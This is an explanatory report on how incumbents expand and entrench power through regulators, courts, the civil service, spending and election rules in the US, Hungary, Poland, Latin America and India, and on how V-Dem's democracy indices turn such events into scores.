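In 1935 the Supreme Court let Congress protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer fraud, from dismissal by the president. He could fire them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Many other commissions had similar rules. Since returning to office in 2025, Trump has dismissed dozens of officials despite such protections, including Rebecca Slaughter, a Democrat on the FTC, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). On June 29, 2026 the Court upheld her dismissal by six votes to three and overruled the 1935 decision.

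In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one person, the president, who must therefore be able to fire anyone who exercises it for him. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) exercises a great deal of that power by enforcing more than 80 statutes, writing binding rules and collecting billions of dollars in penalties. The ruling formally covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service expects that the president can now fire members of dozens of commissions at will.

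The Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates, is the exception. On the same day, the Court voted five to four against letting Trump dismiss Lisa Cook, the Fed governor he accuses of mortgage fraud, while her lawsuit continues. Chief Justice John Roberts cited the country's tradition of protecting central banking from politics. But Bomboy (2026) explains in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* that the ruling was narrow. The administration lost because it had not given Cook a chance to respond, and the Court did not decide whether Trump could remove her after a proper hearing.

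The FTC ruling rests on the theory of the "unitary executive". Voters elect the president but cannot vote out a commissioner, so if the president can't fire her either, no elected official is responsible for what she does. Supporters add that the principle is not partisan. Smith (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter*, writes that the power belongs to "any president". An essay in The UnPopulist, which opposes the ruling, concedes that the theory has a certain logic and that the Democrat Franklin Roosevelt made the same claim. Roosevelt had tried to remove William Humphrey, the FTC commissioner whose case led to the 1935 decision, for obstructing his program. Nobody disputes that presidents may fire the single head of an agency such as NASA, so it is not obvious why five people running an agency should be protected from firing when one is not.

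The essay replies on practical grounds that the executive branch has become so large that it needs an internal separation of powers, mainly to protect expertise from politicians who think only as far as the next election. Central banks are the standard example, and the Court's exception suggests that the majority saw some merit in this argument. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

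Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, noted that Congress had given the commissions broad powers to write rules and judge cases, perhaps only because it thought they would be independent, and that the president now controls those powers too. Congress could take them back, but Gorsuch expects a president would veto the attempt. The Congressional Research Service lists milder remedies, such as requiring a minimum number of members, or a vote from the minority party, before a commission can act. These requirements would slow the agencies down and sometimes stop them from acting.

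Both sides argue mostly about agencies in general, but agencies differ in how much they can help a president keep power. Firing the members of a product safety board does not entrench a president, while control of the agency that licenses broadcasters may affect who becomes the next president. This is a good reason to protect a few agencies more than the rest. The Court did so for the Federal Reserve, but its reason was the bank's history, which does not apply to the agency that licenses broadcasters.

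### Broadcast licenses and mergers in the United States

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has three serving members: the chairman, Brendan Carr; another Trump nominee; and one Democrat, Anna Gomez. The law that created the FCC never expressly protected its members from dismissal, and in December 2025 Carr told senators that it was not an independent agency. Most of the conduct that critics complain about came before the *Slaughter* ruling and did not depend on it. A president who can choose the chairman already has a good deal of control, but the ruling makes it harder for the next chairman to refuse the president's demands.

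The FCC first gained leverage over broadcasters through its power to approve mergers. According to The Desk (2025), a trade news site, the agency held up the sale of Paramount, which owns CBS, to Skydance Media until it received assurances about news operations. It approved the sale in July 2025, weeks after Paramount paid $16 million to settle a lawsuit by Trump over a CBS interview with his election opponent.

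That September Carr publicly threatened ABC's owner, Disney, over remarks by the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Nexstar and Sinclair, which own many local stations, dropped Kimmel's show, and ABC suspended it for several days. Both station owners needed FCC approval for merger plans and rule changes, as Bloomberg Government's *FCC’s Carr Holds Sway Over Local TV Stations Eager to Merge* (2025) reported.

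In March 2026 the FCC approved Nexstar's purchase of a rival, Tegna. In its order, the FCC conceded that the deal did not fit a strict reading of its ownership rules, but argued that applying them strictly would defeat their purpose of balancing local stations against the national networks. This argument is reasonable, and Nexstar would still own less than 15 percent of stations. Carr defended deciding mergers case by case, according to TV Tech's *Carr Defends Nexstar/Tegna Merger, Provides Details on Disney-Owned Station Enforcement Action*. Gomez called the approval a "billionaire bypass" for friends of the White House. No record shows that Nexstar dropped Kimmel in exchange for approval, and the company may have dropped him because it disliked his remarks. But case-by-case approval lets a chairman reward a company without saying so, and a company that knows this can act to please him without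 being asked.

The ABC licenses are a clearer case. On April 28, 2026, the day after Trump called for ABC to fire Kimmel, the FCC ordered Disney's eight ABC stations to apply for license renewals that were not due until 2028. It cited an investigation into possible unlawful discrimination. WABC-TV, the network's New York station, protested in its *Objection to Unlawful Early Renewal* that the FCC had not demanded an early renewal in more than five decades. The FCC told a member of Congress that it had a duty to enforce equal employment rules, which do apply to broadcasters. Disney's diversity programs may have broken those rules. That would justify the investigation the FCC was already conducting, but would not explain why it needed the renewal applications early.

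Disney sued in August, and on November 25 Judge Loren AliKhan temporarily blocked the reviews. She found that Disney was likely to prove retaliation for protected speech and wrote that Carr had treated Trump's rhetoric as his "marching orders" (Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*). The FCC called the ruling wrong on the facts and the law and will appeal (Butts, 2026, *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss*). Disney's victory may not last, since the Supreme Court reversed an earlier order by AliKhan, a Biden appointee, to reinstate Slaughter.

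Disney faced a threat to its stations for seven months. Paramount, which needed a merger approved quickly, settled with the president instead of fighting. A company has less reason to go to court when it has more business pending before the regulator.

### Why courts matter most

The ABC case turned out as it did because a judge could still rule against the government. A captured court does more harm than a captured regulator because courts decide which acts are lawful, including any later steps the government takes to entrench itself.

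In 2010 Fidesz changed the rules for Hungary's Constitutional Court so that the governing majority could nominate judges without the opposition's agreement. Later that year the court struck down a retroactive tax of 98 percent on severance pay, and parliament responded by removing most budget and tax laws from the court's jurisdiction. In 2011 parliament enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15, and the new constitution lengthened their terms from nine years to twelve. A 2013 amendment barred the court from reviewing the content of constitutional amendments. By then Fidesz had chosen most of the judges. In 2020 the court upheld the decree that had exempted KESMA, the largest media merger in the country's history, from competition review.

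The government defended the enlargement as a way to handle more work, and some of the changes had precedents abroad. Capturing the ordinary courts took fewer people. Scheppele told Gultasli that Fidesz appointed the court presidents and some friendly judges on each court, and that the presidents could assign any case to any judge. Most Hungarian judges stayed independent throughout, and an expert rating the whole judiciary could truthfully say so, even though the government needed only the few judges who got the sensitive cases.

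On May 1, 2021, the first day of El Salvador's new Legislative Assembly, President Nayib Bukele's party and its allies voted to remove the attorney general and all five judges of the Supreme Court's Constitutional Chamber. They had the two-thirds majority that the constitution requires, but it allows removal only for causes specified by law. The judges ruled the vote unconstitutional the same night, and police escorted their replacements into the court building. That September the new judges ruled that a president could run for a second consecutive term, although earlier judges had read the constitution as forbidding it. Bukele won again in February 2024 with about 85 percent of the vote.

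In July 2025 El Salvador's assembly removed the limit on re-election altogether, within hours. *Stealth Authoritarianism in El Salvador* (Maldonado, 2026) explains that it could do so because an earlier amendment had ended the rule that two successive assemblies must approve any constitutional change. Bukele's party holds 54 of the 60 seats.

Bukele's supporters say that the old judges had obstructed his emergency measures during the pandemic and that voters had given his party the power to replace them. Bukele also points out that most rich democracies let a head of government run indefinitely. Voters there can usually rely on courts and broadcasters that the head of government did not choose. Bukele is popular, largely because of a steep fall in murders, and Maldonado cites polling in which more than 55 percent of Salvadorans support unlimited re-election. But term limits are meant to bind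 popular presidents, since voters can remove unpopular ones.

If any step was illegal, it was the replacement of the judges on the first night. After that, Bukele's candidacy was lawful because the proper court had approved it, and the 2025 constitutional amendments followed the prescribed procedure.

Presidents on both the left and the right have used courts to remove term limits. In Honduras in 2012, Congress, then led by the conservative Juan Orlando Hernández, removed four of the five constitutional judges. In 2015 their successors lifted the ban on re-election, and Hernández, by then president, went on to win a second term. In Bolivia, the left-wing president Evo Morales lost a 2016 referendum on allowing him a further term. The next year the constitutional tribunal ruled that term limits violated his human rights.

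### Mexico's elected judges

Mexico chose a method that looks more democratic than any of these. In 2023 its Supreme Court struck down President Andrés Manuel López Obrador's changes to the electoral law because Congress had rushed them through. He then proposed that voters elect every judge in the country. His party, Morena, campaigned on the idea and won the 2024 elections by a landslide. The reform became law that September and cut the Supreme Court from eleven members to nine. On June 1, 2025, voters chose all nine and about half of the other federal judges. The rest were to face election later.

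One argument for Mexico's election of judges is that many Mexicans regarded the old courts as corrupt and remote. Relatives of judges held many court jobs, and most crimes went unpunished. Some American states also elect their judges, so the practice is compatible with democracy. The new chief justice, Hugo Aguilar, is an Indigenous lawyer who would have had little chance of getting the post under the old system.

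Critics answer that voters had little real choice. Committees from the three branches of government screened the candidates, but Morena controlled two of the branches, and the judiciary's committee stopped work partway through. Only about 13 percent of voters took part. Printed lists of recommended candidates circulated before the vote, and all nine winners were on them. Three of the nine were sitting justices whom López Obrador had nominated. A new disciplinary tribunal can also punish judges without appeal, and voters elected its members from the same kind of lists. Bolivia is a discouraging precedent, because voters there had elected the judges who freed Morales from term limits, choosing among candidates selected by his party's majority in congress.

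The main problem in Mexico was replacing the whole court at once, rather than electing judges as such. If Mexico had replaced two or three justices at a time, the old members would have remained as a check, and a future opposition could have won some of the seats. Replacing them all at the height of Morena's popularity gave the party much the same result as enlarging the court gave Fidesz. Still, Mexicans, unlike Salvadorans, elect their judges, and if Morena becomes unpopular, later elections could fill the courts with its opponents.

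### Undoing a captured court

In Hungary only the other members of the Constitutional Court could remove a judge, and a court full of Orbán's appointees was not going to do that. Scheppele told Gultasli that a new government may have to break such laws to restore democracy, and that she would have dealt with the court before the president. Human Rights Watch and the Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, insist that every step be lawful. Law and Justice had unlawfully put judges on Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, but the commission opposed dissolving it. The government that replaced Law and Justice has refused to publish the tribunal's rulings, which keeps them from taking effect. Scheppele admits that this is not legal either.

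Any new leader could claim the same license, but she argues that European law would still bind them. A government could break a national rule only to comply with a European one, and she thinks the inter-American human rights system could play the same role in Latin America. This safeguard depends on the government's willingness to obey. In 2021 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights declared that indefinite re-election is not a human right and is incompatible with representative democracy. El Salvador belongs to that system, but its assembly legalized indefinite re-election in 2025.

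## Changes to administrative rules, election rules and the civil service

A government whose allies run the regulators and courts can also rewrite the rules that officials apply, often without passing a new law. Legislatures tend to write statutes in general terms and let presidents, ministers or agencies fill in the details. Rules made under this delegated authority bind people much as statutes do. American agencies issue about 3,000 rules in a typical year, while Congress passes at most a few hundred laws.

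### Why rules suit an incumbent

Most administrative rules are harmless, and a modern state could not work without them. But a leader who wants more power has good reasons to prefer a rule to a bill, because a rule needs no vote and so can't be blocked by the opposition or by doubters in the leader's own party. Rules are also usually too technical to get much press coverage. In 2026 the Federal Labor Relations Authority, which resolves disputes between the US government and its employees' unions, moved decisions about union elections from career regional directors to political appointees. Formally, this changed only who makes the decision. The American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE) and seven other unions sued, and a court struck the rule down in July 2026, according to AFGE's list of its cases.

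Administrative action can also take effect before a court rules on it. In February 2025 the Trump administration fired thousands of probationary employees, mostly people in their first year or two on the job. Judge William Alsup ruled that September that the government's personnel office had no power to order the firings, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump HR Office Illegally Directed Worker Firings, Judge Rules* (2025) reported. But he did not order agencies to reinstate the workers, because he expected the Supreme Court to overturn such an order and thought too much time had passed, according to Michigan Public's *A judge ruled their firings were illegal* (2025).

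A successor can undo a rule as easily as the incumbent made it. Trump created a category of easily fired career officials by executive order in October 2020, and President Joe Biden revoked the order within days of taking office. A rule therefore entrenches a leader only if it improves the leader's chances of staying in office or if its effects continue after it is revoked. For example, experienced officials who have found other jobs may not come back when the rule changes.

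### From an old statute to a new power

Trump's second attempt to create that category, now called Schedule Policy/Career, shows how a government can base a new measure on the wording of an existing statute. The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 lets most federal employees contest a dismissal before an independent board, but it exempts posts of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character". Another section lets the president make "necessary" exceptions to the competitive civil service.

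For decades the exemption covered political appointees, who numbered about 4,000 in a workforce of 2.3 million. Trump's order of January 20, 2025 extended it to career staff who influence policy. The administration reads the exemption's wording broadly enough to include people who work with draft regulations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026).

The next choice is who should act. When an agency makes a rule, the Administrative Procedure Act normally requires it to publish a draft, invite comments and give reasons, and a court can overturn the rule if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Courts have held that the president is not an agency under this law. The Office of Personnel Management wrote a general rule creating the category but let the president decide which jobs to put in it. The Congressional Research Service notes that this raises doubts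 about whether courts can review his list of jobs under the Act.

An agency also has to repeal any older rule that conflicts with the new one. In 2024 Biden's OPM had issued regulations to protect career staff from this kind of transfer. According to Defense One (2026), Trump officials first suggested that the president could simply "nullify" them. OPM instead went through the full procedure and adopted the new rule in February 2026, although 94 percent of the more than 40,000 comments opposed it. An agency has to answer the main objections but does not have to follow the majority of commenters. Nick Bednar, a law professor who had warned against the policy, argues in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) that OPM ignored or misrepresented many of the objections.

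On June 3, 2026, Trump signed an order moving about 8,000 employees into the new category. A 229-page appendix lists job titles, and agencies had seven days to carry out the order.

A court could have stopped the plan at several points. In the 1980s, in *NTEU v. Horner*, an appeals court threw out a similar reclassification because OPM had not shown that it was necessary. Opponents of the January 2025 order sued within days, and the government replied that they were challenging "speculative possibilities", since it had not yet moved anyone. Judges in Washington and Maryland paused the cases until OPM finished its rule, and the Washington judge then agreed that the union there should wait for the president's list. Each delay was reasonable, because courts are supposed to decide real disputes, not hypothetical ones. But because of the delays, no court had ruled on whether the order was legal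 when it took effect, sixteen months after the first lawsuit.

Congress could define the phrase, withdraw the president's authority or refuse to fund the transfers, and members have introduced a bill to limit reclassification. Trump would presumably veto the bill, so it would need two-thirds support in both chambers. Congress also needs to know the order's scope. In July more than fifty Democrats demanded more information because the public documents had too little detail to show that scope, according to Wagner (2026), in *More than 50 Dem lawmakers demand more Schedule F transparency*.

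### The case for and against easier firing

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) argues that voters elect a president to carry out policies, and that officials who shape them should answer to him. Removing a career employee often takes a year or more, so agencies seldom try. The *Fact Sheet* also says that some career staff refused to work on policies they disliked in Trump's first term. It cites a poll in which a plurality of senior officials in Washington said they would ignore a lawful order from him if they considered it bad policy. The jobs remain career positions with nonpartisan hiring, and agencies may not fire people for their political affiliation. Supporters also point out that Florida, Georgia and Texas already let managers dismiss many state employees at will.

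People of both parties have fairly complained that removals are slow. The promise not to fire people for their politics is harder to rely on, because the agencies that do the firing will enforce the ban themselves for the reclassified staff, as OPM (2026) acknowledges. Until now an independent office investigated such firings. The Government Accountability Project's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed by a whistleblower charity and a group for federal retirees, collects statements about the purpose of the policy. On the day he signed the first order, Trump said of firing federal bureaucrats that "it should be all of them". Before he became vice president, JD Vance said he would advise Trump to "replace them with our people".

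The list of 8,000 positions is well below the 50,000 the administration first estimated. Bednar suspects that the administration began with senior supervisors, who fit the statute best, to win a favorable ruling before adding others. The list already includes epidemiologists and physicians at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and 137 positions at the White House budget office, which has 518 employees. His theory is plausible but unproven, and the administration may have decided that 8,000 was enough. Officials may also become more compliant without any dismissals because they know they are now easier to dismiss.

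The litigation is still at an early stage. The Maryland court had granted no relief by mid-October 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. Trump*. The Washington challengers, who filed their new complaint in June, argue that Congress meant the exemption only for political appointees and that employees have a right to a hearing before they lose their protections.

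The administration has also fired some career staff, including Maurene Comey, without relying on any rule. It argues that Article II of the Constitution lets the president dismiss anyone in the executive branch. Ruling for Comey, Judge Jesse Furman wrote that this argument would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system", as Wagner (2026) reports in *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*. If the Supreme Court disagrees with Furman, the president will not need Schedule Policy/Career to fire career staff.

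### Inspectors general and mass departures

Inspectors general audit federal agencies from within and report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. Four days into his second term, Trump fired about seventeen of them by email. The president may remove an inspector general, but a law strengthened in 2022 requires him to give Congress thirty days' notice and detailed reasons for each case. The emails cited only "changing priorities". Trump called the firings "a very common thing to do". He had one precedent in Ronald Reagan, who dismissed all the inspectors general in 1981 and later rehired some.

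Eight of the fired inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate them, because he could give Congress notice and fire them again thirty days later. The notice requirement was meant to let Congress object before the inspectors general left, but they had been gone for eight months when she ruled.

About 317,000 employees left the federal government in 2025 and about 68,000 joined, according to Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. Roughly half of those who left had accepted an offer to resign and stay on the payroll for several months. The White House calls the workforce the smallest since 1966 and says agencies still deliver their core functions. Unions challenged the resignation offer in court, arguing that Congress had not approved the money. A judge dismissed their case, and an appeals court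 heard their appeal in July 2026.

A smaller government doesn't in itself help a president stay in power. Most of these employees had nothing to do with elections, investigations or the press, and voters are entitled to choose a smaller state. The risk of entrenchment depends on which jobs were vacated and who fills them. OPM began asking job applicants to name one of Trump's executive orders and explain how they would advance it. In September 2026 a judge blocked the question nationwide as a likely violation of free speech, and OPM replaced it. Another OPM rule, which unions are challenging, lets the office declare a serving employee unsuitable, order the removal and hear the appeal itself. A president might eventually use software to do some of the work instead of hiring loyal replacements.

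### Withholding money

Impoundment means the executive refuses to spend money the legislature has approved. It weakens the legislature's main check on a president and lets the president reward some places and punish others. After Richard Nixon withheld billions of dollars for programs he disliked, Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. The Act lets a president ask Congress to cancel spending and hold the money for 45 days while Congress considers the request. If Congress does not agree, the president must release the money.

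Trump used this procedure in the usual way in June 2025, and Congress agreed to cancel about $9 billion, mostly in foreign aid. On August 28 he asked it to cancel another $4.9 billion in foreign aid. That money was due to expire 33 days later, when the budget year ended on September 30, so he could hold it until it lapsed even if Congress ignored him. No president had tried this method, called a "pocket rescission", since 1977, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, considers it illegal.

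Aid organizations were already suing over frozen funds, and on September 3 Judge Amir Ali ordered the administration to spend the money. On September 26 the Supreme Court suspended his order for about $4 billion, which expired four days later. Three justices dissented. The majority's preliminary view was that the government had probably shown that private groups cannot sue to enforce the 1974 Act.

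The White House defended the cuts as savings on wasteful programs. It also argued that the Act sets no deadline for a request. Supporters of impoundment cite presidents as far back as Thomas Jefferson, who declined to spend $50,000 on gunboats in 1803. But if the Court's preliminary view holds, almost nobody can enforce the Act. The Government Accountability Office can sue but has done so only once, in 1975.

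Foreign aid has little effect on American elections. A more worrying case came in October 2025, when the Energy Department canceled about $7.6 billion in grants for projects in sixteen states, all of which had voted against Trump in 2024. In January 2026 a judge ruled that canceling the grants in his case on this basis violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

### Hungary's election law

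In December 2011 Fidesz passed a new election law for Hungary. It cut parliament from 386 seats to 199, with 106 filled by the winners of local districts and 93 from party lists in a national vote. Three changes helped the largest party. The share of seats filled by districts rose from 46 percent to 53. The law abolished the second round, in which opposition voters could unite behind one candidate. It also introduced "winner compensation".

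Hungary had long given parties some credit toward list seats for votes cast for their losing district candidates. Suppose Fidesz wins a district with 20,000 votes, against 12,000 and 8,000 for two rivals. Under the old principle, the rivals' combined 20,000 votes would count toward their parties' list seats. Under the 2011 law, Fidesz also gets credit for 7,999 votes, the part of its lead it did not need to win.

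| Election | Largest party | List vote | Districts won | Total seats | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 (old law) | Fidesz | 52.7% | 173 of 176 | 263 of 386 | 68.1% |
| 2014 | Fidesz | 44.9% | 96 of 106 | 133 of 199 | 66.8% |
| 2018 | Fidesz | 49.3% | 91 of 106 | 133 of 199 | 66.8% |
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54.1% | 87 of 106 | 135 of 199 | 67.8% |
| 2026 | Tisza | 55.3% | 96 of 106 | 141 of 199 | 70.9% |

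In 2014 Fidesz's vote share fell by almost eight points, and it kept its two-thirds majority with 133 seats, the minimum required. A left-wing alliance won 25.6 percent of the list vote and the far-right party Jobbik won 20.2 percent, so together they had slightly more support than Fidesz. But they ran against each other in every district, and Fidesz won 96 of the 106. Winner compensation gave it about six more seats. Without them it would have had about 127 and could not have amended the constitution alone.

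Fidesz also drew the district boundaries. In Democracy Paradox's *Kim Lane Scheppele on Hungary's Narrow Path Back to Democracy*, Scheppele says that rural votes counted two to three times as much as urban ones. District size alone can't explain that gap, because the law aims to keep every district within 20 percent of the average, which allows a ratio of 1.5 at most. The rest would have to come from packing left-wing voters into a few districts that their parties won by wide margins.

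The government had a case for reform. Hungary's parliament was large for a country of ten million, and in 2005 the Constitutional Court had found the old districts too unequal in size. The old law also gave winners a large seat bonus, as the 2010 result shows. Many democracies have single-round districts, and in 2024 Britain's Labour Party won 63 percent of the seats with 34 percent of the vote. But Labour had not written Britain's election law, and a majority of that size gives a British government no extra constitutional powers.

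Szwed (2025), in *Choice Illusions*, criticizes scholars of Hungary and Poland for concentrating on the courts and taking the ruling parties' popular majorities for granted. The table's results for Hungary partly support this criticism. Fidesz won two thirds of the seats in both 2014 and 2018 with less than half the vote, while telling its critics that it spoke for the majority. It won a majority of the vote in 2022, but after twelve years of the media control described earlier.

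In 2026 the election law again worked as written, but this time it helped the opposition. Magyar's Tisza party won 96 districts, as many as Fidesz had in 2014. The rules favored Fidesz as long as its opponents were divided and the countryside was loyal, and in 2026 neither was true. Scheppele attributes Tisza's win to high inflation and visible corruption as well as Magyar's long campaign in the countryside. The result has since become evidence in the dispute over whether experts had rated Hungary too harshly.

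Tisza's early changes to the constitution both help and constrain the party. The sixteenth amendment limits anyone to eight years as prime minister over a lifetime, which binds Magyar but also bars Orbán, who has served twenty years. The seventeenth lets an ordinary majority change many policy laws for which Orbán had required a two-thirds majority. That gives up an advantage Tisza could have kept, and a future Fidesz government would also benefit.

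### Who is on the voter roll

An administration can also affect an election by deciding who may vote in it. In June 2025 India's Election Commission ordered a complete revision of the voter roll in Bihar, a poor state of about 130 million people that was due to vote that autumn. The revision needed no new law. Officials had about a month to collect a form from every voter. People missing from the 2003 roll had to prove when or where they were born, and younger voters had to produce documents for a parent as well.

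The roll had 78.9 million names before the revision. The August draft left out 6.5 million of them. The commission said that 2.2 million of these people had died, 3.6 million had moved away or could not be found, and 0.7 million were registered twice. After corrections and new registrations, the final roll had 74.2 million names, a net cut of 6 percent.

The commission argued that it had not thoroughly revised the roll for more than twenty years, and that a roll full of dead and duplicate voters makes fraud easier. The BJP added that the revision would remove illegal immigrants. Opposition parties said that the demand for papers would most burden the poor, migrant workers and Muslims, who tend not to vote for the BJP. They also distrusted the commission. Since 2023 the prime minister, a minister he picks and the leader of the opposition have chosen its members, so the government always has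 two of the three votes.

Both sides had some evidence. Activists brought two people to the Supreme Court who were alive but had been left off the draft roll as dead. The court let the revision continue but made the commission publish the missing names and the reasons for omitting them, and later made it accept Aadhaar, the national identity card that most Indians have. The judges were surprised that the parties' 160,000 local agents had filed only two objections by late August. The parties said officials were refusing to accept objections.

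Wrongful removals almost certainly did not decide the election. In November the BJP's alliance won 202 of 243 seats and led its main rival by more than 4 million votes. Most of the removed names belonged to people who had died, moved or registered twice. But in 2020 the two alliances had finished about 13,000 votes apart. In an election that close, mistakes in 1 percent of the 6.5 million removals would have affected about 65,000 voters, five times the gap. The commission then extended the revision to twelve more states and territories with about 510 million voters. To judge whether the revision favors one party, outsiders would need to know how many eligible voters of each party were removed, and the commission does not know how people vote.

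### Undoing the rules in Poland

Magyar could change Hungary's rules lawfully because he had two thirds of the seats. Donald Tusk's coalition, which replaced the Law and Justice party (PiS) in Poland in December 2023, had 248 of 460 seats. That was enough to pass laws, but overriding a presidential veto takes three fifths of the votes, and the president, Andrzej Duda, was a PiS ally. Tusk's government therefore turned to decisions that needed no statute, using many of the same tools as the governments it criticized.

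Tusk's government started with public television, which had become a PiS mouthpiece. In 2016 PiS had given the power to appoint the broadcasters' managers to a new council that it controlled. Tusk's culture minister bypassed the council and dismissed the managers under ordinary company law, acting for the state as the broadcasters' owner. When Duda vetoed the broadcasters' funding, the minister put them into liquidation, which let them keep operating under managers he had appointed. The government argued that the council had been unconstitutional from the start, and the Constitutional Tribunal had ruled against part of the PiS reform in 2016. But the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, a frequent critic of PiS, had serious doubts about the method, and the courts that register companies disagreed about whether to record the changes.

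In January 2024 Poland's justice minister removed the national prosecutor, Dariusz Barski, by declaring that his 2022 appointment had never been valid. The law protected Barski from dismissal without the president's consent. That September three Supreme Court judges ruled that the appointment was valid. The government disregarded the ruling because the three owed their posts to a judicial council that PiS had remade. European courts had held that judges appointed through this council did not form a properly independent tribunal, which supported the government's objection, but a minister was still deciding for himself which rulings to obey.

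Party funding raised the same problem. In August 2024 the election commission cut PiS's public subsidy after finding that the party had misused state resources in its 2023 campaign. A chamber of the Supreme Court whose judges were all appointed through the remade council overturned the decision, but the finance minister declined to pay the full amount. PiS could say, with some justification, that the government was withholding money that a court had ruled its main rival should receive.

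The government cannot dismiss all of that chamber's rulings, because the chamber also decides whether elections are valid. In January 2024 it confirmed the election that brought Tusk to power. In July 2025 it confirmed that Karol Nawrocki, the candidate PiS supported, had won the presidency, and the government let him take office. Nawrocki has the same veto Duda had, so the coalition still cannot replace the chamber by statute without his consent.

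## How democracy indices turn events into scores

The measures described so far change a country's score on a democracy index only if they change someone's answer to a fixed question. V-Dem publishes its whole method, from the questionnaire to the formulas, so outsiders can trace step by step how an event affects a score.

Three V-Dem scores matter here, and all run from 0 to 1. The Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) covers elections, the right to vote, whether voters choose their rulers, and freedom of expression and association. The Liberal Component Index (LCI) covers civil liberties, equality before the law, and the limits that parliament and the courts place on the executive. The Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) combines the EDI and the LCI.

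### What V-Dem asks its experts

Suppose the president of a well-run democracy lawfully replaces 2,000 career officials at the tax office with party loyalists. V-Dem's staff record plain facts such as election results but rely on the yearly survey of specialists for anything that takes judgment, so nobody enters this event into a database. *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) sets a target of five experts for every question, at least three of whom should be citizens or permanent residents of the country. About 85 percent of the experts are academics. V-Dem turns away people with close ties to a party or to senior officials, and it keeps the experts' names secret because taking part could be dangerous in some countries.

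Two of the survey's questions relate closely to the event. The first, in V-Dem's codebook, is about how far the state hires, fires and promotes people for their connections rather than their skills. A 4 means that connections decide no appointments, a 3 means only a few, and a 0 means all of them. Experts are meant to consider the average if parts of the administration differ. The tax office is a small part of any government, so an expert who knew all about the 2,000 loyalists might still answer 3. Trump made it easier to fire people from 8,000 American federal jobs, which are likewise well under 1 percent of the federal workforce.

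The appointments question does not affect the LDI, because it is not among the items that V-Dem (2026) lists for any of its indices. A country could fall from 4 to 0 on this question and keep the same democracy score.

The nearest question that does count is called "rigorous and impartial public administration". It asks whether officials generally obey the law and treat like cases alike. The expert chooses among five answers:

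| Rating | Arbitrary or biased administration is |
|---|---|
| 4 | very limited |
| 3 | limited |
| 2 | moderate |
| 1 | widespread |
| 0 | rampant |

This question is about what officials do, so replacing them should not change the answer until the new ones behave differently. It also covers only officials who "handle the cases of ordinary people". If the new tax office audits fifty opposition donors and treats ten million other taxpayers fairly, an expert could honestly answer 4. The question is a sensible measure of how a state treats its citizens in general, but a poor way to detect selective enforcement, which needs only a few targets.

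### Reconciling strict and lenient experts

Two experts who agree on the facts may still give different ratings, because one may call a bias "limited" that the other would call "moderate". V-Dem corrects for this with the kind of statistical model that testing companies use to score exams.

The model assumes that each country has a true position on a continuous scale, and that each expert perceives that position with some error and turns it into a rating using their own cutoffs. Suppose a lenient expert gives a 3 to any country above 0.5 and a strict one only to countries above 1.0. If both perceive a country at 0.8, the lenient expert gives it a 3 and the strict one a 2. The model uses all the ratings to estimate each country's position and each expert's cutoffs and reliability.

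If experts rate only one country, a low score could mean that the experts are strict or that the country's officials are biased. V-Dem therefore asks some experts to rate a second country, and several hundred have done so. It also asks experts around the world to rate the same short descriptions of imaginary countries. If an expert rates these lower than most others do, the model adjusts for the expert's apparent strictness. Coppedge and colleagues concede that rating a second country does not fully make scores comparable across countries, and they add further statistical corrections. There is a separate dispute over whether experts share a bias that no such correction would remove.

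Cutoffs also affect how quickly the model can detect a slow decline. If the country in the example slips from 0.8 to 0.6, neither expert changes the rating. At 0.4 the lenient expert moves to a 2, but the strict expert's rating stays the same. Having five experts with different cutoffs helps because a steady decline will cross some cutoffs sooner than others. But a government's many small changes can still add up before any expert's rating changes.

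V-Dem's experts can give the exact date of a change, and V-Dem then weights the year's score by days. A change on October 1 affects only a quarter of that year's score, which V-Dem publishes the following March. Each March V-Dem also recalculates the scores for all earlier years, so the 2018 score in today's dataset may differ from the one published in 2019.

### From ratings to the LDI

The question on impartial administration is one of ten items in V-Dem's index of equality before the law and individual liberty. The others are access to justice, predictable enforcement of laws, property rights, religious freedom, freedom to travel at home and abroad, and freedom from torture, political killings and forced labor. An incumbent who expands power through the law does not need to weaken most of these.

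V-Dem combines the ten items by factor analysis, which gives more weight to items that tend to rise and fall with the rest. About half of the variation in the administration item is unrelated to the other nine, which lowers its weight. Under the standard formula, it gets roughly 8 percent of the weight, compared with 19 percent for access to justice.

The LCI is the plain average of this index and two others, so the administration item has less than 3 percent of the weight. The index of judicial constraints has five items, on the independence of the courts and the government's respect for their rulings and for the constitution. The index of legislative constraints has four, including one on whether bodies such as the prosecutor general or an ombudsman would investigate the executive.

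The EDI combines five indices, for clean elections, freedom of association, freedom of expression, elected officials and suffrage. Half of it is a weighted average, in which clean elections, association and expression count twice as much as the other two. The other half is the product of all five, so a very low score on any one pulls down the whole index. For example, a country that scores 1 on elected officials and suffrage and 0.88 on the other three has a weighted average of 0.91 and a product of 0.68, which gives an EDI of 0.80.

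The formula for the LDI follows the same logic, and it is the same in V-Dem's 2025 codebook and its 2026 methodology:

LDI = 0.25 × EDI^1.585 + 0.25 × LCI + 0.5 × EDI^1.585 × LCI

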